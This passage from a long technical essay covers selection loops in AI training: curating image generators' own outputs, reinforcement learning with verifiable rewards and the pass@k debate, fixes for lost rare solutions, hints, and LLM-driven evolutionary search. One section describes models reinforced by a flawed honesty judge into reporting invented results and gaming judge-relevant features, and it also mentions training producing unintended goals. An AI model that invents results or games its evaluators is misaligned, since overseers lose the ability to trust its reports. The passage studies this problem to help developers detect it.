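Suppose fine-tuning reproduced the frequencies of the selected pictures exactly, and the selector always kept the best of four. In the second round, each candidate would be as good as the best of four original draws, so the winner would be as good as the best of 16. After t rounds, the model's ordinary output would match Best-of-N with N = 4^t. After seven rounds, N would be 16,384, and top-scoring pictures with a base rate of one in 10,000 would make up 81% of outputs. Each round would need only four candidates per training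 picture, and the final model would need one draw per output.

Scoring errors compound in the same way, because retraining spreads a flaw that earns a high score as fast as a real improvement. Four rounds correspond to N = 256, and by that point the weak reward model in the language-model experiments was lowering accuracy for some models.

### Repeated choice among K samples

People do not always pick the same picture, so Ferbach and colleagues use a softer rule. Each picture has a reward r, and a person who sees K pictures picks each with a probability proportional to its weight, w = e^r. The model then learns the distribution of picked pictures perfectly. In each round, the probability of a picture is multiplied by

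the average of K × w/(w + total weight of its K − 1 rivals)

over rivals drawn from the current model. This factor is always below K. When K is large, it approaches w divided by the average weight of the model's pictures, so the odds between two pictures change by the ratio of their weights. After t rounds, the model is the same as one trained to maximise reward with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, so each additional round loosens the tie to the original model.

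The table shows three kinds of picture, with weights 1, 2 and 4, when K is large. The original model generates the middle kind once in 10,000 pictures and never generates the best kind.

| Round | Ordinary (weight 1) | Better (weight 2) | Best (weight 4) | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 90.7% | 9.3% | 0 | 0.084 |
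| 13 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0 | 0.248 |
| 15 | 23.4% | 76.6% | 0 | 0.179 |
| 20 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0 | 0.009 |

The better kind's share seems to change little for ten rounds, and then it takes over within a few more. With K = 4, it would need about 20 rounds to pass one half, instead of 14. The best kind stays at zero because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight rises in each round by at least

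((K − 1)/K) × (variance of the weight)/(highest weight the original model can produce)

Progress in the average reward depends on variation, as in the breeder's equation. The average approaches the highest reward within the original model's range, and the variance eventually falls to zero. The variance can grow first, as in the table, for the same reason that a rare maize allele contributes more variance as it becomes common.

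The proof assumes unlimited samples, but in their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures per round and kept 2,500. At that sample size, the better kind of picture in the table would have about a 61% chance of being absent from the first training set. If it were absent, a model that copied its training set exactly would never produce it again, however much people liked it.

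The CIFAR-10 test also showed that selection can change something the reward does not target. Ferbach and colleagues first rewarded a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, and airplanes dominated within ten rounds, as expected. They then rewarded confidence in any class at all. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

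### What fresh real data changes

Mixing in real pictures can restore what the model has lost, but it also dilutes selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for where the mixture settles when K is large and preferences stay fixed.

Suppose half of each training set in the example is real, and that 1 in 10,000 real pictures is of the better kind and 1 in 10,000 is of the best kind. The best kind is no longer stuck at zero. Its share passes 30% by round 16 and settles at 33%, while the better kind ends at about 1 in 10,000. If 90% of the data is real, the best kind settles at only 1.5 in 10,000. Selection still multiplies its share by about four, but selected pictures make up only a tenth of the training set, so 0.4 of the share carries over to the next round and real data has to supply the rest. A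 rare kind can become common only if its weight relative to the average, times the selected pictures' share of the training set, is above one.

The share of real data therefore matters when selection is strong, but the number of real examples matters when pictures disappear by chance. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) models a learner that copies a finite sample of its parent's output without selection, which is mathematically the same as genetic drift. It measures diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ. When real examples are a small minority, one per round preserves two-thirds of the real data's diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Keeping one particular rare item takes far more real examples. By the 3/p rule, an item that makes up one real example in 10,000 needs about 30,000 real examples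 in every round to be included reliably.

In one of Gilestro's tests, an image generator trained repeatedly on its own output went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds. With about 10% real data, it kept all thirty. A developer with a fixed amount of real data can also preserve more of what is at risk by choosing examples of it. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when the data covered every topic.

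### Recent experiments with the loop

People's preferences may change as they see more generated pictures. Wei and colleagues let the preference drift towards whatever the model currently produces. On CIFAR-10, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while an initial preference for cats raised the share of cats instead. When 90% of the training data was real, the classes stayed close to equal proportions in both runs.

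They also chose real data to keep four classes above 8% each. When real data made up half of the training set, with equal amounts of every class, all four classes fell below the target. A mixture with more of the threatened classes met the target with real data making up only a third of the training set. Pictures of those classes cost more to collect, so the total cost was about 7% higher.

Using several scorers can also preserve variety, as real data can. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) switch at random between scorers that prefer different classes. With one scorer, the final model was about as varied as a model that draws a single class. With two, it was as varied as one that draws three classes equally often, and with five, about 5.4 classes. When one of two scorers made only 30% of the choices, nearly all of the variety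 disappeared. The paper's theorem protects a minority preference only if its scorer separates its favourites clearly enough from the majority's. The theorem also requires the original model to produce some of each scorer's favourites, so adding scorers cannot help if the original model never produces the desired outcome.

The single-model results may not hold when generators learn from each other. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that, in that setting, adding human-selected pictures to one model's training can make that model match its users' preferences less well in the long run.

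Developers can also stop after one round. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on 100 of its own pictures. They had a language model rewrite 10,000 prompts, generated pictures from the new wording and kept those that three reward models scored highly. They then trained the generator to produce these pictures from the original prompts. The retrained versions beat methods that used thousands of human comparisons, including on two scorers that were not used in the selection. Part of the gain probably came from the rewritten prompts, which made good pictures more common before selection began. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) notes that pushing harder on a reward often makes pictures less varied and their content unrecognisable.

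### The breeder's equation applied to image models

In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) used quantitative genetics to explain why pictures get worse in such a loop. They worked with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In each round they fine-tuned the original model on the previous round's pictures, then generated one new picture for each prompt. Because every round restarted from the same model, only the pictures passed from one round to the next.

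The loop ran for six rounds on four collections: Pokémon characters, handwriting-style drawings, celebrity photographs and butterflies. The pictures deteriorated in all four. The *guidance scale* mattered most of the settings varied. At each step the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the guidance scale multiplies the difference between them. At a scale of 7.5, a common choice, colours became saturated and patterns repeated. At 1.0 the pictures blurred until they had no structure. Values around 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the collection, slowed both kinds of damage.

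The trait they followed was high-frequency power, which measures how much fine detail and sharp contrast a picture contains. They treated it like oil content in maize. It is normally distributed, with a heritable part and an environmental part, and in each round *truncation selection* removes fixed shares of the pictures from the two ends of the distribution. Let c₁ be the distance between the kept pictures' average and the overall average, in standard deviations, and c₂ the share of the variance that remains among the kept pictures. Yoon and colleagues assume that all of this remaining variance becomes heritable in the next round, and that new environmental variance, σE², is added. The total variance then follows

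next variance = c₂ × current variance + σE²

and settles at σE²/(1 − c₂). Putting this into the breeder's equation gives the eventual change in the average per round:

c₁ × c₂ × σE/√(1 − c₂)

Keeping the top 5% gives c₁ = 2.06 and c₂ = 0.14. The variance settles at 1.16 times σE², and the average moves by 0.31 environmental standard deviations every round, indefinitely. In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, however, variance disappears and progress stops. The results differ because the noise assumed here adds new heritable variation every round, much as mutation does in an inbred line.

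The theorem follows from its assumptions, but the link to fine-tuning is mostly assumed. Nobody selected any pictures in the experiment, so Yoon and colleagues treat a guidance scale of 7.5 as keeping the top 5%, 2.5 as keeping half with a slight preference for more detail, and 1.0 as keeping the lower 30%. But guidance changes which pictures the model produces, whereas truncation discards some of those it has already produced. They took the starting heritable standard deviation, 0.056, from the original pictures but set the environmental standard deviation to 0.25 without measuring it, so the simulation begins with a heritability of about 5%.

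The rules for the average and the variance are also hard to reconcile. If each new picture were a copy of a selected one plus noise, the variance would follow the formula above. But the average would move all the way to that of the selected pictures, about seven times as far per round as the theorem predicts when the top 5% are kept. Because so many values were chosen by hand, the close match to six rounds of measurements is weak evidence for the mechanism. Yoon and colleagues could test it by fine-tuning on the most detailed 5% of pictures and measuring how much of their extra detail carries over to the next round, as breeders do to find realised heritability.

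Stable variance in one trait is also weak evidence of stable variety overall. In every experiment, a separate measure showed a fall in how much of the original collection the generated pictures covered.

The remedy, ReDiFine, has two parts. During fine-tuning, it hides the prompt from the model 20% of the time, so that the model's estimate without a prompt also improves. During generation, it starts at a guidance scale of 7.5 and lowers it step by step. With the same settings on all four collections, ReDiFine did about as well as the best fixed scale for each. In a longer test, it kept quality about the same for 12 rounds, while the best fixed scale eventually failed. Either part alone did better than both together on the Pokémon pictures, but much worse on the celebrity photographs.

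Yoon and colleagues compare the hidden prompts to mutation. Real mutation adds heritable variance, but the mutation term in their equation only increases the total variance, which lowers heritability and slows the response to selection. The remedy's success therefore does not depend on the biological comparison and is only weak evidence for it.

Their results also suggest limits to what real data can do. Even when 90% of each training set was real, the distance between the generated and original Pokémon collections doubled in six rounds. Wei and colleagues found that class proportions stayed stable with the same share of real data, but a model can keep producing every class equally often while its pictures get worse. The theories of selection assume perfect learning, so they leave out the errors that fine-tuning and generation add in each round.

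### Is training like selective breeding?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI may produce goals its designers did not intend, just as natural selection favoured reproduction but produced humans who use contraception. One reply is that selective breeding is a closer comparison, because developers choose the training data and what to reward, just as dog breeders chose where dogs lived and which ones had puppies. On this view, the fair test is how well dogs behave in the settings people bred them for, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

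The comparison with dog breeding accurately describes the developer's control, and retraining an image generator on its own selected pictures fits it well. But the comparison is less reassuring about new situations. Dogs' good behaviour around people is weak evidence of what a far more intelligent dog would do with more power, and breeders have often changed traits they were not watching, such as the leg strength of meat chickens.

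Breeding and training also differ in where new variation comes from. A breeder has to wait for mutation or recombination to supply it and cannot choose its direction. In training, a gradient step changes each weight in the direction that makes the selected examples more likely. Many outputs depend on the same weights, so the step also changes the probability of outputs that were not in the training set.

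Suppose the selected pictures are half red cubes and half blue spheres. A model that learns colour and shape separately will give each colour and each shape a probability of one half, so a quarter of its pictures will be red spheres, even though none of the selected pictures contained one. In the idealised update of Ferbach and colleagues, every picture has its own probability, so red spheres would stay at zero if they started there. Real networks fall between these two cases because they learn some of the connections between features. The result can resemble genetic recombination, although the process doesn't combine genes from parents.

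Gilestro measured this departure from exact copying. Two kinds of sequence-generating network gave probability to items absent from their training data, and so lost variety more slowly than expected from drift. The image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Shared weights can therefore take a model beyond its selected examples, but whether this slows or speeds the loss of variety depends on the network. Some of the new outputs in Gilestro's tests were also spurious, and the next round of selection removes such mistakes only if the selector recognises them.

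## Reinforcement learning on problems a model almost never solves

Developers train language models with a loop like the one for images, but with an automatic checker in place of people's preferences. The model attempts a problem several times, the checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests. Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It is a form of cumulative selection, because each update changes the model that makes the next attempts. But training can reinforce a correct attempt only after the model has produced one.

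### Groups in which every attempt fails

A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with each other. Each attempt receives an *advantage*:

(its reward − the group's average reward)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a single correct attempt out of eight has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the problem adds nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight succeed.

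| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All 8 attempts fail | All 64 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 99.92% | 99.4% |

When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts gives GRPO no reward signal 92% of the time.

A long training run can still collect some successes. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained a model for 1,000 updates, each with 256 problems and eight attempts per problem, or about 2 million attempts in all. If the model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts on every problem, a run of that size would produce about 205 successes, and at one in a million it would produce about two. Successes on different problems can reinforce each other only if they depend on the same weights.

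With unlimited samples, training would preserve rare correct answers. Wu and colleagues derive the best possible update for a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, which grows as the penalty weakens. A factor of 9,999 would raise a success rate of one in 10,000 to one half. All correct answers to a problem become more likely by the same proportion, so no solution is lost and the chance of at least one success in k attempts cannot fall, although in real training it often does.

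### Base models that overtake trained ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate

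1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong attempts)/(ways to choose k of all n attempts)

The estimate of pass@k from n attempts at a problem is the share of all possible sets of k of those attempts that include a correct one. With two correct attempts out of 256, the estimate of pass@64 is 44%. Researchers average the estimates over all the problems in a test. When k equals n, the estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1, so luck matters most for problems that the model solves about once in n attempts.

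Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, but fell with 256 attempts.

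A model given many attempts may reach the right final answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

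*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right after training. Before training, the model got all 29 wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but it solved each of them at least once in 64 random attempts. Because it already solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts, the result provides little evidence about problems with a base rate near zero.

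### Newer results on both sides

The best-known counterexample is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Its developers reported in 2025 that long training helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve puzzles on which the original model did badly. Wu and colleagues tested this with thousands of attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the original model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. Across all tasks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed 175 that the original model solved.

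Some of these changes are due to chance, since even two identical models would differ on questions that each solves about once in the whole set of attempts. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain a ratio of more than three to one.

The clearest evidence that training can extend what a model solves comes from *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026), which trained models to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A formal specification states exactly what counts as a correct output. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, a trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model's pass@256 was 85.7%, below the trained model's pass@8 of 88.2%.

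| Trained model and tasks | Attempts per problem | Solved only by the trained model | Solved only by the starting model | Share of the starting model's failures that the trained model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, mathematics | 4,096 or 8,192 | 9 | 62 | 7% |
| ProRL, other tasks | 1,024 to 16,384 | 39 | 113 | 6% |
| AuXSpec, Lean specifications | 256 | 33 | 1 | 77% |

The two studies differ most in their tasks. Mathematics problems are familiar to ordinary language models, and ProRL's starting model could already solve 91% of them with enough attempts. Specifications in this format were almost new to the model that Wang and colleagues used. It solved 14.3% of the problems in four attempts before any training, and fine-tuning on accepted examples raised this to 40.7% before reinforcement learning began. They also rewarded partial progress, and in many of the training tasks the model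 had to repair its own failed attempts.

Longer training does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues made a single pass through 13,637 tasks. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 training steps. Its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Over that period, the number of problems it had gained relative to the start fell from 13 to 5, and the number it had lost rose from 22 to 61.

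Whether a problem looks unsolvable also depends on the number of attempts. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 97% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, but only a 44% chance in 8,192. The starting model in AuXSpec might therefore solve some of the 33 problems if it had as many attempts as ProRL's did. AuXSpec also relied partly on language models to judge success. Experts confirmed 90 of the 100 accepted specifications they reviewed, so a few of the 33 may be false acceptances.

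### Possible in principle, reachable in practice

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Because of softmax, a model can in principle already produce almost any solution, so Wu and colleagues distinguish this nominal support from practical access. They call a question accessible if the model's probability of solving it in one attempt is above a chosen threshold, such as one in 10,000. Training can move a question from far below the threshold to far above it without making any impossible answer possible, but for someone limited to 1,000 attempts, the model has still gained an ability.

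Training can move a model's output further from the base model than selection can. Best-of-N can shift the output by a KL divergence of at most log N nats (natural-log units). Reinforcement learning can reach text 30 nats from the base model, which Best-of-N would need about e³⁰, or 10¹³, samples to find.

But a large distance does not always mean a new behaviour, because any particular long answer is improbable even if the behaviour it shows is common. A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes an emerging consensus that training mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

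### How small groups lose rare correct answers

Suppose a model solves a problem half of the time, almost always by a common method and 1% of the time by a rare one. If a group contains right and wrong answers but no example of the rare method, training makes the common method more likely. Probabilities must sum to one, so the rare method can become less likely even though it is correct.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. If μ is the chance that an attempt is correct and τ the chance that it is correct by the rare method, a group of N attempts changes the model without including the rare method with probability

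(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

In the example, this is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers, so they don't change the model. Very large groups usually include the rare method. Common group sizes fall between these extremes, where the risk is high.

Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B fitted this pattern. Its average pass@256 on six mathematics benchmarks was 75.0% after training with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Plyusov and colleagues' remedy is to multiply every advantage in a group by

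(1 − share of correct answers)^γ

where γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight then has about a third of its usual influence, while a group with only one keeps 94%. With groups of eight, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%, at no extra sampling cost. The untrained model's pass@256 was 70.5%, so the remedy restored what training had lost but added nothing beyond it. On tests outside mathematics, pass@256 rose from 55.9% to 63.3%, still well short of the untrained model's 70.7%.

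Training on other problems can also make a problem unsolvable for the model. Plyusov and colleagues saw pass@k fall during training even in a maze task where each maze had only one accepted path. Zhou suggests this can happen because a problem whose attempts all fail provides no training signal to preserve its rare solution, while updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights.

Zhou's remedy is base anchoring. The frozen original model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If at least one succeeds, the trained model learns from that problem with ordinary GRPO. If all eight fail, it instead receives a penalty for moving away from the original model on that problem. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, this gave the following results, averaged over three training runs.

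| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Zhou also looked at problems that the original model solved on roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Ordinary training lost 654 of these and base anchoring lost 91. These counts are uncertain because another table in the paper lists only 201 and 73 losses over all problems, without explaining why the totals are smaller. Zhou states that the method does not discover solutions the original model lacks. The method also does little to make a very rare behaviour common. At a base rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and training then penalizes change on that problem instead of rewarding success.

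A third remedy is to protect individual tokens that are unlikely but still plausible in context. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that training gradually removes the less likely uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Increasing randomness in general also made irrelevant words more common, and performance collapsed sooner. When they protected the plausible tokens instead, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 percentage points better than earlier methods.

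### Demonstrations and hints

All three remedies preserve successes the model can already find. When it finds none, the developer has to change which solutions it proposes. One way is to fine-tune it on worked solutions from people or a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every k they tested, unlike the models that had learned only from their own attempts.

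Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning on solutions with reinforcement learning more closely, using the same base model and the same problems for both. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer than the base model on four. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@1 (40.8% compared with 36.0%), but fine-tuning gave a higher pass@256 (66.9% compared with 55.2%).

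The two methods can also work in sequence. The smaller AuXSpec model, with 9 billion parameters, originally solved 0.7% of the specification problems when given four attempts at each. Fine-tuning on examples that had passed the checks raised this to 24.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.7%. After fine-tuning, about one attempt in ten succeeded, which was frequent enough for groups of attempts to contain a reward.

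A smaller intervention is to put part of a solution in the prompt as a hint and reward the model for completing it. Suppose a solution needs two steps, and the model gets each one right once in 100 tries and both right once in 10,000. If the hint supplies the first step, one attempt in 100 succeeds. Once the model has learned the second step reliably, it should also succeed about once in 100 tries without the hint, and ordinary training can then teach it the first step. *QuestA* (2025) analyses a simplified version of this idea, in which a good hint reduces the number of samples needed to roughly its square root. The gain lasts only if the model can still use the second step when the prompt contains no hint.

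The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of such hints on about 8,000 training problems. The model failed all four attempts on 25.56% of them, and this proportion fell as the hints came closer to a full solution. Training with hints raised the model's average benchmark score only from 79.41 to 80.13, so making more training problems solvable did not improve the model's ability by a comparable amount.

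The developer also has to decide when to withdraw the hints. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a schedule in which the revealed fraction of a solution shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the model's initial success on that problem. Taken literally, the formula never withdraws the hint from a problem the model could not solve at the start. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints and uses them only when every ordinary attempt has failed. Each hint is scored on whether it leads to some successes and whether these are likely to carry over to the question without the hint.

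The position of the hint in the solution also matters. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) supplies only the steps where the model gets stuck and gradually removes them. The resulting model beat both its base model and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning at every k tested. Its lead narrowed as k grew, so part of the gain probably came from solving more reliably the problems that the other models could also solve.

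### From no successes to nearly all

Two experiments from 2025 started with problems that the model never solved, and neither used hints. In the first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find the path to a given endpoint on a map with ten paths leading out from a centre, each ten points long (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*). Ordinary reinforcement learning left its success rate at zero.

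Three other, more elaborate methods also failed. Two of them reward each step according to whether it makes success more likely. If no continuation ever succeeds, no step appears to help, so these methods have nothing to reward. Prakash and Buvanesh then used a more capable model to judge the steps. This produced a signal about half of the time, but the learner still failed, possibly because the capable model's way of solving the problem was too different from the learner's. The third method rewards a varied set of attempts in the hope that one will succeed, but it became unstable when nearly all of them failed.

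Adding an equal number of easier maps, with five paths of five points each, fixed the problem without any change to the training algorithm. The model learned the easier maps first and eventually solved about 85% of the hard ones. Even a model trained only on the easier maps solved about 65% of the hard ones. Other easy maps did not help. The model learned to check two paths and then guess when the easy maps had two paths of five points, and to look up the answer without searching when they had five paths of two points. To help, an easier task therefore has to require the same skill as the hard one, and a developer may not know in advance which tasks do.

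The second experiment, in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), rewarded partial progress. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for a puzzle about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it before. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not improve it. When they instead rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, still writing almost no fully correct programs.

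Using the two rewards in sequence worked much better. Training started with partial credit, then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a correct program about every 13 steps. On another group of programming tasks, trained models could handle harder versions of the tasks and new combinations of familiar skills, but did badly on problems that needed a different kind of idea.

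The initial success rate may not have been exactly zero, since finding no successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles is compatible with an average rate of up to about one in 4,300. But pass-or-fail training failed from that starting point and succeeded after the warm-up, so in practice partial credit was what allowed it to work. Partial credit rewarded the intermediate steps, whereas conditions in the glucose-fed flasks did not reward weak citrate use.

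Partial credit can also reward the wrong intermediate behaviour. Wang and colleagues scored each specification by the first check it failed, which produced a useful signal in more than 85% of the specification groups with no fully accepted answer. They gave a low score to specifications that merely restated the computation, because a higher score would have encouraged them whenever the group contained nothing better. Programs that were correct but slow received half credit. These slow programs grew to 67% of the larger model's correct programs, then fell to 0.4% as fast ones appeared. They still made up 30% at the end for the smaller model, which found fast programs less often.

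### Behaviours that are harder to verify

None of these experiments rewarded an alignment behaviour such as honesty about failure, but the same arithmetic applies. If a model admits failure once in 10,000 attempts, 99.92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no honest answer. If a harmful behaviour is equally rare, nearly every group will contain only acceptable answers, so training will have nothing to penalise.

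The results depend much more on the checker. A mathematics checker accepts few wrong answers, but if only one answer in 10,000 honestly admits failure, a judge of honesty with a likelihood ratio of 90 would accept mostly invented results, and training makes every accepted answer more likely. If training reinforced all accepted answers equally, the finished model would admit failure only about 0.9% of the time, the same as the share of honest answers among those the judge would have accepted before training. Even a group of entirely dishonest answers could do harm, because one false acceptance is enough to give it a reward signal.

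Training can also weaken the link between score and quality. When the two are correlated, choosing a high-scoring answer from a fixed model usually improves quality too. Training could raise the typical score just as much by changing only the features that the judge responds to, with no gain in quality. Selection from a fixed model doesn't change how score relates to quality in the answers it draws from, though it can still select the answers that the judge overrates most.

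The methods for changing what a model proposes are not limited to mathematics problems. A developer could demonstrate honest admissions, or prompt the model to check whether it finished and then remove the prompt, as Anthropic did with its instructions about ethical reasoning. The developer could also make tasks impossible, for example by deleting a required file, so that a program can recognise any reported result as invented. The path-finding experiment suggests that a model trained on obviously impossible tasks might learn to look for a missing file instead of judging whether its own work succeeded. Partial credit for expressing doubt could similarly teach it to express doubt about everything.

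Such tasks would let developers check honesty during training, but most real failures are less obvious than a missing file. The trained specification writers did well on a separate benchmark of 189 problems, but those problems were of the same kind, with equally clear standards. Zhou warns that base anchoring does not correct a biased checker or prevent unsafe behaviour outside the mathematics it was tested on. To find out whether the model was also honest outside the training tasks, a developer would need to test it on naturally occurring failures that people had investigated independently and that were kept out of training.

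## Evolutionary search with a language model proposing the variants

Reinforcement learning builds on a model's successes by changing its weights, while evolutionary search keeps the weights fixed and puts the best earlier attempts into the next prompt. This is a form of cumulative selection if later proposals inherit what made the earlier ones good. Researchers can test for this by comparing the search with independent sampling on the same budget, but such comparisons have produced conflicting results.

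### The loop

FunSearch popularised this approach in 2023, when it used a language model to write functions that helped solve open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind (2025), which built it, says this was the first time language models had helped discover provably correct new knowledge in this way. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present FunSearch's successor, which rewrites whole files of code. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

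1. Pick a parent from a database of earlier programs, and a few other programs as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and a description of the task.
3. Ask a language model to propose changes to the parent.
4. Apply the changes and score the new program.
5. Add the program and its scores to the database.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps varied ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the model never trains on the target problem.

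AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method of the previous 56 years. The program that found it came from 15 successive mutations. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. These results show that evolutionary search can find rare solutions, but they don't measure how many the same model would have found if it had started from scratch each time.

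### What a parent in the prompt changes

A language model's proposal distribution depends on its prompt as well as its weights. Suppose a good program needs two ideas, and the model includes each one in 1% of its programs, independently. About one program in 10,000 has both, so finding one reliably takes about 30,000 draws. Suppose instead that the search first finds a program with the first idea, which takes about 300 draws, and adds it to the prompt. If the model keeps that idea 90% of the time and still adds the second 1% of the time, 0.9% of its new programs have both, and finding one reliably takes about 330 more draws.

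This works only if the scorer rates a program with one of the two ideas above a program with neither. The model also has to keep the parent's good parts while changing something else. If it writes each program without using the parent, the chance of getting both ideas stays at one in 10,000. If it copies the parent too closely, it rarely adds the second idea.

A prompt can also supply information that the model lacks. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), evolution that relied on the model's own knowledge raised the score on a molecular prediction task only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the score stopped improving after one generation. When the system also researched the problem and put the findings in the prompt, the score reached 0.815.

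All of these changes disappear when the prompt is removed. The model that rarely admits failure might do so more often if a developer included some of its own honest answers in the prompt. Without those examples, its rate would return to one in 10,000.

### A test on scientific formulas

*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) tested whether selected parents help a model find the formula behind a set of measurements. The main comparison used 25 problems with three runs each, and every method could call the model 100 times per run. The first method made each call independently. The second included the best formulas so far in later prompts. The third showed the model several good formulas and told it to combine their best components.

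Li measured error on data outside the range used to fit the formulas, and expressed it as a fraction of the variance of the true values. An error of 1 is therefore no better than always predicting the average. Li counted a run as solved if its error was below one millionth.

| Method | Median error | Runs solved, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 0.049 | 16 |
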